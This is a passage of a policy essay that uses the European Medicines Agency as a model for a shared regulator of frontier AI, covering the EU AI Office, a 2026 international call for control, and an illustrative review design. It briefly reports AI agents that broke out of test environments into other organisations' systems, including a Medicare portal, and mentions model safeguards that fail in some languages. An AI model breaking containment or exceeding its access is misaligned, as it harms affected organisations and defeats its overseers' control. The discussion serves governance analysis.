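About nine-tenths of the EMA's budget comes from fees that companies pay for reviews and for keeping their drugs on the market. Most of the rest is public money from the EU. The EMA passes part of the fees to the national agencies whose staff do the assessments. EU law fixes the amounts, and a company pays for a review whether the EMA recommends approving or refusing its drug.

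A company that is refused approval can ask the EU courts to annul the Commission's decision. Judges check whether the EMA and the Commission followed the procedure, gave adequate reasons and avoided obvious errors, but they don't repeat the scientific review. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal of Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, because one of the experts consulted had an interest in a competing product. The ruling also meant that the EMA had to reconvene the outside experts who had advised it on another drug, lecanemab, which delayed its first opinion on that drug.

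Patients have much less access to the courts, since EU law rarely lets people challenge a decision addressed to someone else. It is also hard to tell who is politically responsible. If a drug turns out badly, a national minister can blame the Commission, and the Commission can point to the EMA's opinion, which came from experts at the national agencies. Röttger-Wirtz thinks the mixture of national and European steps in the recognition procedures raises the same problem.

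### Slow, industry-funded and uneven

The most common complaint is that Europe is slower than the United States. The earlier comparisons support this, but the EMA can't do much about companies that apply in the United States first or take months to answer questions. Criticism of the political stage is fairer. The Commission took five months to decide on lecanemab after the committee's positive opinion, and the committee reviewed the drug again during that time without changing its opinion.

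Critics have also argued since the agency's early years that it favours companies because it depends on them for money and information. Gehring and Krapohl cite a 2001 survey in which more than 90% of applicant companies, and all 15 national regulators at the time, were satisfied with the agency. Doctors and patients were only slightly less positive. This is weak evidence against bias, since companies would also be satisfied with a regulator that favoured them. The agency's refusals of aducanumab and, at first, lecanemab are better evidence, because both makers were large companies with a lot to lose. A government worried about fees could still replace some of them with public money, which would cost little compared with a health budget.

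A few well-staffed national agencies do a large share of the lead assessments. Smaller countries vote on every drug, but someone with a week to read another agency's report can't examine it as closely as its authors did. The EMA encourages teams from several countries to share an assessment, which spreads the skills more widely. The British agency had been one of the busiest, so Brexit meant finding new lead assessors for more than 370 medicines. Other countries took over this work before the UK left. A shared regulator with only one or two strong members might not recover from losing one.

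Concentrating the work also raises the risk that one mistake reaches every country, as in the earlier example of ten regulators. The CHMP's two lead assessors and its other members reduce that risk if they form separate opinions, but much less if everyone defers to the first report.

### The African Medicines Agency

African Union leaders adopted a treaty for a continental medicines agency in February 2019. It came into force in November 2021, after 15 countries had ratified it. The agency is based in Kigali, Rwanda. Its first director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, the former head of Ghana's regulator, was appointed in 2025. By comparison, the EMA opened less than two years after its founding law, and the Commission granted the first central approval in October of the same year.

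The African agency will coordinate joint reviews, evaluate selected products and help national regulators improve, but those regulators will still grant permission for sale in their own countries. In that respect, the agency resembles Europe's committee of 1975 or 1987 more than the EMA.

A stronger African agency would have had few capable national regulators to draw on. By August 2025, only nine regulators across the African Union's 55 countries had reached level three on the WHO's four-level scale. When the EMA opened, it could borrow experienced reviewers from its member countries. The African agency has to train many of its reviewers first or rely on the few countries that have them, and those countries need them at home.

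EU law also binds member states more firmly than the African Union's rules bind its members. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, and the Commission can take a government that ignores it to court. The African Union's model law on medicines, adopted in 2016, is optional, and each country may adapt it. The treaty establishing the African Medicines Agency binds only the countries that ratify it, and about half had done so by mid-2024.

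Smaller groups of African countries have cooperated on medicines for longer. Since 2013, regulators in southern Africa have reviewed applications together through ZaZiBoNa, a scheme named after its founders Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia. Each country then decides separately, and companies can wait a long time for national approvals after a favourable joint review. Europe had the same problem until 1995. Still, the scheme has given reviewers the kind of experience working together that Europeans gained in the 1970s and 1980s, and a continental agency may eventually benefit from it.

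### Conditions that another field would have to meet

We can't tell from a single success which of its features were necessary, but Europe's failures before 1995 and Africa's slower start help to identify them. Each condition below comes with a question to ask about another product or group of countries.

- **Common criteria came first.** European countries had spent thirty years agreeing what evidence to demand. Would members already ask a company for roughly the same file, and refuse it on the same grounds?
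- **Several members could do the work.** How many could lead an assessment, and would the group manage if the strongest one left?
- **The decision was binding.** If a government ignored the shared decision, could a court or another body make it comply?
- **National regulators kept a role.** They lost the final say but gained a vote on every drug, and they share the fees. What would existing regulators get in return for giving up their own decisions?
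- **Centralisation began with new products.** Nobody had old decisions on biotechnology drugs to defend. Is there a category on which members haven't yet taken positions?
- **The shared question was narrow.** Members didn't have to agree on price or on who should get the drug. Can they agree on approval while leaving their most contentious differences to national governments?
- **Companies had a reason to apply.** The central procedure opens the whole EU market, and for many drugs there is no other way in. Would a company lose more by staying away than by submitting to the review?
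- **The product outlasted the review.** A drug that takes 400 days to approve can earn money for a decade or more. How long is the review compared with the time for which the product stays useful?
- **A country could protect itself in the meantime.** Denmark could stop using a vaccine within a day. If one member suspended the product, would its people actually be safer?

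## A shared regulator for frontier AI

No group of countries has set up an AI equivalent of the European Medicines Agency. The closest is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for all 27 EU countries. A developer can put a model on the EU market without the Office's approval, and the Office then checks whether the developer is complying with the EU's AI Act.

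### What the AI Office can do

The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

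The office usually starts with a request for information. Each request must state its legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines for wrong or incomplete answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers aren't good enough, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can also tell the developer to reduce a risk, and in extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it or order a recall (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

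The Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June to advise the office. The panel can ask for information and formally alert the office to a dangerous model, but it doesn't vote on models the way the EMA's committee votes on drugs. Every EU country gets at least one expert and no more than three, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), who works for a member of the European Parliament, blames member states for these quotas and says he would have preferred to choose on expertise alone. He doubts that a country as small as Malta or Cyprus can always supply someone who knows frontier AI well.

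Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission has since announced 38 more posts and is building its own secure test environments.

### The first four months

The office sent its first formal requests in late August. One set went to about ten developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, as Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The office asked them how they secured their models, used outside testers and monitored models after release. It sent another set, on copyright and training data, to a larger group.

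OpenAI and Anthropic soon needed closer attention because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and made formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October. On 6 November the office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

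The companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission received the replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

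The episode shows why supervision is weaker than approval, though four months is too short a time to judge a new regulator. When a drug company leaves something out of its application, the EMA pauses its review, which delays the drug's approval. But customers can keep using an AI model while the AI Office waits for information the developer left out of its answers.

### The September call for an international body

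Finland and Norway launched their call for control of frontier AI on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) was published with a list of signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted leaders and ministers from 21 countries, plus the Commission, in the version the Dutch government published the next day. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan or India.

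The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release by independent evaluators with enough access to test models properly. They want governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region can get trusted evaluations. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

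That is much less than a shared regulator. A body can write a standard and check that a company has followed it without the power to keep a model off the market. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency's inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, but national regulators license power stations. The call also leaves the thresholds and testing rules for later negotiation, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out.

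Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four kinds of body that governments might create:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement about opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help countries put them into practice and possibly monitor compliance.
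- A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, rather as the vaccine alliance Gavi does for vaccines.
- An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together on safety, with shared facilities like those of the physics laboratory CERN.

The institution proposed in the September call matches the governance organisation almost exactly. A shared regulator would need that organisation's standards and would benefit from the safety project's research, but none of the four institutions would make binding decisions on individual models.

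### An illustrative design

The following example shows how a shared regulator modelled on the EMA might work. No government has proposed this design, and the numbers only serve to make the example concrete.

**Members.** The founders are the EU and the twelve countries outside it whose leaders or ministers were on the call's first list: Norway, Iceland, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Moldova, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Together they have more than 700 million people. The EU joins as a bloc because its members have a common AI law and probably couldn't add a permit individually.

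**Trigger.** A developer must apply for approval before offering a model in any member country if training used more than 10^26 operations, or if tests show that the model, whatever its size, has dangerous ability in hacking or biology. As of May 2026, the computing threshold alone would have covered only three known models. An updated model needs a new review if it scores much higher on those tests than the last version the agency fully reviewed.

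**Assessment.** Two national institutes lead each review, and each designs its own tests. Suppose each team would miss a given danger 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 1% of the time. If using the same methods leads them to the same result in half of cases, and their mistakes are independent in the rest, both miss it 5.5% of the time. It's therefore worth paying for two separately designed sets of tests.

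A committee of experts votes on whether the model, with its safeguards, stays within agreed limits on three dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The EU has four of the sixteen votes, and every other member has one. Approval requires eleven votes, or thirteen if the weights will be published, because nobody can reverse publication.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 60 days before the application | The developer notifies the agency, and two institutes start testing early versions |
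| Day 1 | The developer submits the final version and its release plan |
| Day 21 | The lead institutes send their report to the whole committee |
| Day 28 | The developer answers questions and fixes what it can |
| Day 35 | The committee votes |
| Day 42 | The decision takes effect in every member, unless governments with eleven votes object |

Each member gives the shared regulator's approvals legal effect by passing a law that bans the supply of a covered model without approval and fines companies that ignore the ban. In the EU, the Commission would probably have to issue the formal decision, because EU law limits what agencies may decide. A member cannot permanently keep an approved model off its market merely because it judges the same evidence differently. But each member still decides whether its schools, hospitals and ministries use the model, and keeps its own laws on privacy, work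 and speech.

In an emergency, a member can immediately suspend a model on its own territory, as long as it tells the agency by the next working day. The committee then has 14 days to end the suspension or extend it to all members.

To protect secrets, testing takes place at the developer's premises or at one of two secure sites, and the developer keeps control of the weights. Only the lead teams see the most dangerous details, such as a working method for getting round the safeguards. The other experts read the results at the secure sites, where the agency logs every visit. The public gets the reasons for the decision, including any dissent, but no details that would help someone misuse the model.

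### One American model goes through

Suppose an American company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in Texas and wants to sell it in the member countries. The company notifies the agency, which picks the Canadian and Singaporean institutes to lead.

With the safeguards off, the model breaks into a simulated hospital network in 14 of the Canadian team's 20 attempts, but in only 3 of the Singaporean team's 20. The teams compare notes and find that the Singaporean network ran newer software, so the model is dangerous mostly to hospitals that haven't updated their software. The Singaporean team also finds that the safeguards hold in English but often fail in Swahili, which the company fixes before day 28.

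The committee votes 12 to 4 to approve the model on the condition that only vetted security teams may use its full hacking abilities for the first month, so that they can find the weak spots before anyone else does. The four dissenters include experts from countries whose hospitals can't update their software in a month. Those countries must still allow the sale, but they can ask the developer and the agency for help with their defences.

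Meanwhile, the company started selling the model in the United States on day 1, because American law doesn't require it to wait. A criminal with an American account has had six weeks to attack hospitals in Kenya or Portugal before anybody there could buy the model to defend them. The review has given members better safeguards and a fairly good idea of which systems are in danger, but they have still been exposed to that danger while waiting.

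Two months later the company improves the model's programming skills. The new version also does much better on the hacking tests, so the company has to apply again, but only for that part of the review.

### How it compares with the EMA

Several of the conditions that helped the EMA would hold here too. Frontier models are new enough that few members have old decisions to defend, and the committee's question doesn't cover most of what governments disagree about. National institutes would keep paid work and a say in decisions. A market of 700 million people is large enough that most developers would rather apply than stay out, at least while the review takes six weeks and its requirements aren't too demanding.

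Expertise is a much bigger problem. Of the ten members of the international network of government AI testers, only five were among the call's first signatories: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission. If the agency reviewed fifteen models a year, it would have thirty lead roles to fill. Each of the five would have to lead six reviews a year, or ten if only three of them were capable of leading reviews. The British and American institutes, which have some of the most experience with frontier models, would be outside the agency.

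The members also haven't had thirty years to agree on what evidence to demand. The testers' network finished its first joint guidance only in 2026. A government that ignored the agency would also be hard to compel. The EU's courts can order Spain to comply with a shared decision, but no court has that authority over Canada, Kenya and Türkiye together. A treaty could create an arbitration panel and take away the votes of a member that defied it. This would help somewhat, but it probably wouldn't stop a government that was determined to ignore the agency.

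Timing is also tight. A drug can be on sale for years after a 400-day review, but a leading AI model has tended to keep its lead for about seven weeks, one week longer than this review takes. The early testing matters more than the six-week review period, because a developer whose model nobody had seen before day 1 would need far longer.

A shared regulator for the EU alone would be easier to set up. The Union could amend the AI Act to require approval for the most capable models, and it already has shared laws, courts and a market of 450 million people. The regulator would still be short of testers, and it would not protect people in a country outside the EU, such as Kenya, unless that country chose to rely on its decisions.

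### If the home country stays out

The agency's main power is over sales in its member countries. It can't enter a laboratory in California, order a company to stop training, or see a model that nobody has submitted. Its access to a model before release depends on how much the company wants to sell in those countries.

The home government could take that access away. The American directive of June 2026 barred foreign persons from two Anthropic models, and a similar order during a review would shut out the Canadian and Singaporean testers. The agency could then only wait or refuse a model that its members already couldn't legally use.

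Members would do better to negotiate with the US government beforehand. They could offer to accept some American test results, invite American observers and share their own findings, in return for a promise that export controls won't interrupt a review. An administration that wants American models to sell abroad has some reason to agree.

### If the developer stays away

A shared regulator can't force companies to sell in its member countries, so a company may decide that applying isn't worth it, or launch there a few months late. With more than 700 million customers in those countries, companies seem unlikely to withhold a general product entirely, but a specialised tool or a small company's model might never be released there.

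Refusing a model could also weaken members' defences against cyberattacks. If attackers elsewhere had a model that was very good at finding software flaws, hospitals and banks in the member countries would need something comparable to defend themselves. The agency could reduce this risk by offering developers a quicker permit, based on the early tests, to supply a model to vetted defenders.

The Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), confirmed to parliament that European users had lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an American decision alone, with no European say and no right of appeal. A shared regulator wouldn't have changed that, but it might have given its members a single body through which to complain and staff who knew which other models could do the same work.

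### If the harm comes before release

The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are a test of how far a market regulator's powers extend. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions AI acting outside human control as one of the risks the rules address. But the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin think this puts the summer's incidents outside the Act.

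However, Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the dangers of developing them as well as of selling them, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts eventually accept that argument, the AI Office will have some control over tests anywhere in the world, as long as the developer also sells in Europe. Otherwise, the office will regulate only released models.

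A treaty could require a permit before anyone in a member country connects an unreleased frontier model to the open internet, and apply the same rule to foreign companies that rent computers there. The agency would need an indirect method for tests in the United States. It could ask every applicant for its worldwide record of escapes and an inspection of its test environment, and make developers with bad records wait for approval. Medicines regulators similarly inspect foreign factories and refuse products from those that fail.

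This gives companies a reason to contain their models but doesn't protect anyone from the first escape. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal would still have got in. Australia would have received a report sooner, if OpenAI knew what had happened, and could have imposed a penalty afterwards.

### If a member leaks or blocks

A test report on an unreleased model would be valuable to competitors and intelligence services. Several of the thirteen members have AI companies, and some members wouldn't normally share secrets with one another. A leak could also do more harm than a leak of the confidential drug data that the EMA handles every day, which would mostly cost a company money. For example, a leaked method for getting round a model's safeguards could help someone attack a power grid.

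Limiting the dangerous details to two lead teams reduces the number of people who could leak them, but it also means eleven members have to vote partly on trust. The logs would help trace a leak, and the agency could then bar the institute responsible from leading reviews. Developers would probably insist on a say in which countries could lead. The agency should let them object to a conflict of interest but not choose their examiners.

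A member might also vote against an American model to protect a domestic company. It would need other members' support, because blocking an approval takes six votes and even the EU has only four. But the EU could block the publication of weights by itself. Each expert would have to give written reasons tied to the three agreed dangers, and the developer could challenge a refusal before the arbitration panel. The EU courts have overturned one drug refusal because an expert had an interest in a competing product.

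Emergency suspension would be easier to abuse, since a member can impose it alone. A leading model has typically kept its place for about seven weeks, so even a baseless suspension of fourteen days could cost a developer a lot of sales. The committee could move faster in doubtful cases and publish its verdict, but it can't rule out this kind of abuse without taking away a member's ability to protect itself.

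### Objections

One objection to a shared regulator is that it would come too late. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, said of the September call that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He would rather enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is probably right that it would take years. The African Medicines Agency appointed its first director more than six years after leaders adopted its treaty. But governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate, and much of the preparation for a shared regulator, such as developing common tests and training staff, would be useful even if the treaty failed.

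**Members would agree only on weak rules.** Majority voting stops one reluctant member from blocking a decision, but every member must sign the treaty itself. Needing member states' approval can shape a body's design, as it did with the scientific panel's national quotas. A government that wants investment could refuse to join unless the danger limits were high, and stricter countries would then have to accept models they would have refused alone. The EMA avoided this partly because its members had already agreed on demanding criteria. Countries haven't agreed on such criteria for AI, so it would be safer to begin with a few that want strict rules and let others join on those terms.

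**One body would have too much power.** A mistaken approval would reach 39 countries at once, and a mistaken refusal would deprive all of them of a useful model. Lobbyists and spies would also have a single target. The second team of testers, the published dissents and the right to suspend are meant to reduce these risks, but they only work if somebody uses them. If the smaller members stop reading reports critically, the thirteen members will in effect have only one or two regulators. Whoever can switch off a model in 39 countries could also use that power for purposes other than safety, though limiting the grounds for refusal to three dangers makes this harder.

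**The United States and China would be missing.** The leading developers are in those two countries, so the agency would regulate buyers' access to models that others build. President Trump already accuses the EU of using its tech laws against American firms, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions further. A shared regulator that refused an American model could bring tariffs on all its members. But the United States would find it harder to punish thirteen members than to pressure one, and companies would have one review to pass instead of thirteen. Virkkunen thinks countries that now reject regulation will soon accept it, because without rules they risk very serious incidents. She may be right, but a shared regulator would have to work even if those countries continued to reject regulation.

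### A small group or the whole world

Unlike the small group, a universal body that included both the United States and China could set conditions on training and testing where they happen, and developers couldn't avoid those conditions by choosing which customers to serve. Poorer countries would also have a seat without having to build an institute first.

A shared regulator would have trouble deciding anything, because the two countries with the most to lose would want a veto and each would suspect the other's testers of spying. More governments seem willing to join when the commitment is less binding. Britain and Japan weren't among the call's first signatories, but both took part in President Macron's remote meeting on AI safety on 9 November, where seven companies promised to disclose known risks and prepare ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI*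 found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could supervise models in different ways, which suggests she isn't about to accept another body's decisions.

A group of willing countries could start sooner, bind its members more tightly, and expel a member that leaked information. It would protect members best against dangers from using a model in their own territory, such as a medical assistant whose safeguards fail in the local language. It would protect them much less against a cyberattack launched from outside or a model whose weights were published elsewhere.

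A universal body and a smaller group of countries can do different work. Incident reports are most useful when every country contributes, and technical standards are most useful when every developer uses them, so both belong in a universal body even if its rules stay voluntary. Binding approval suits a smaller group because members must trust one another's testers, and only a few countries have testers at present.
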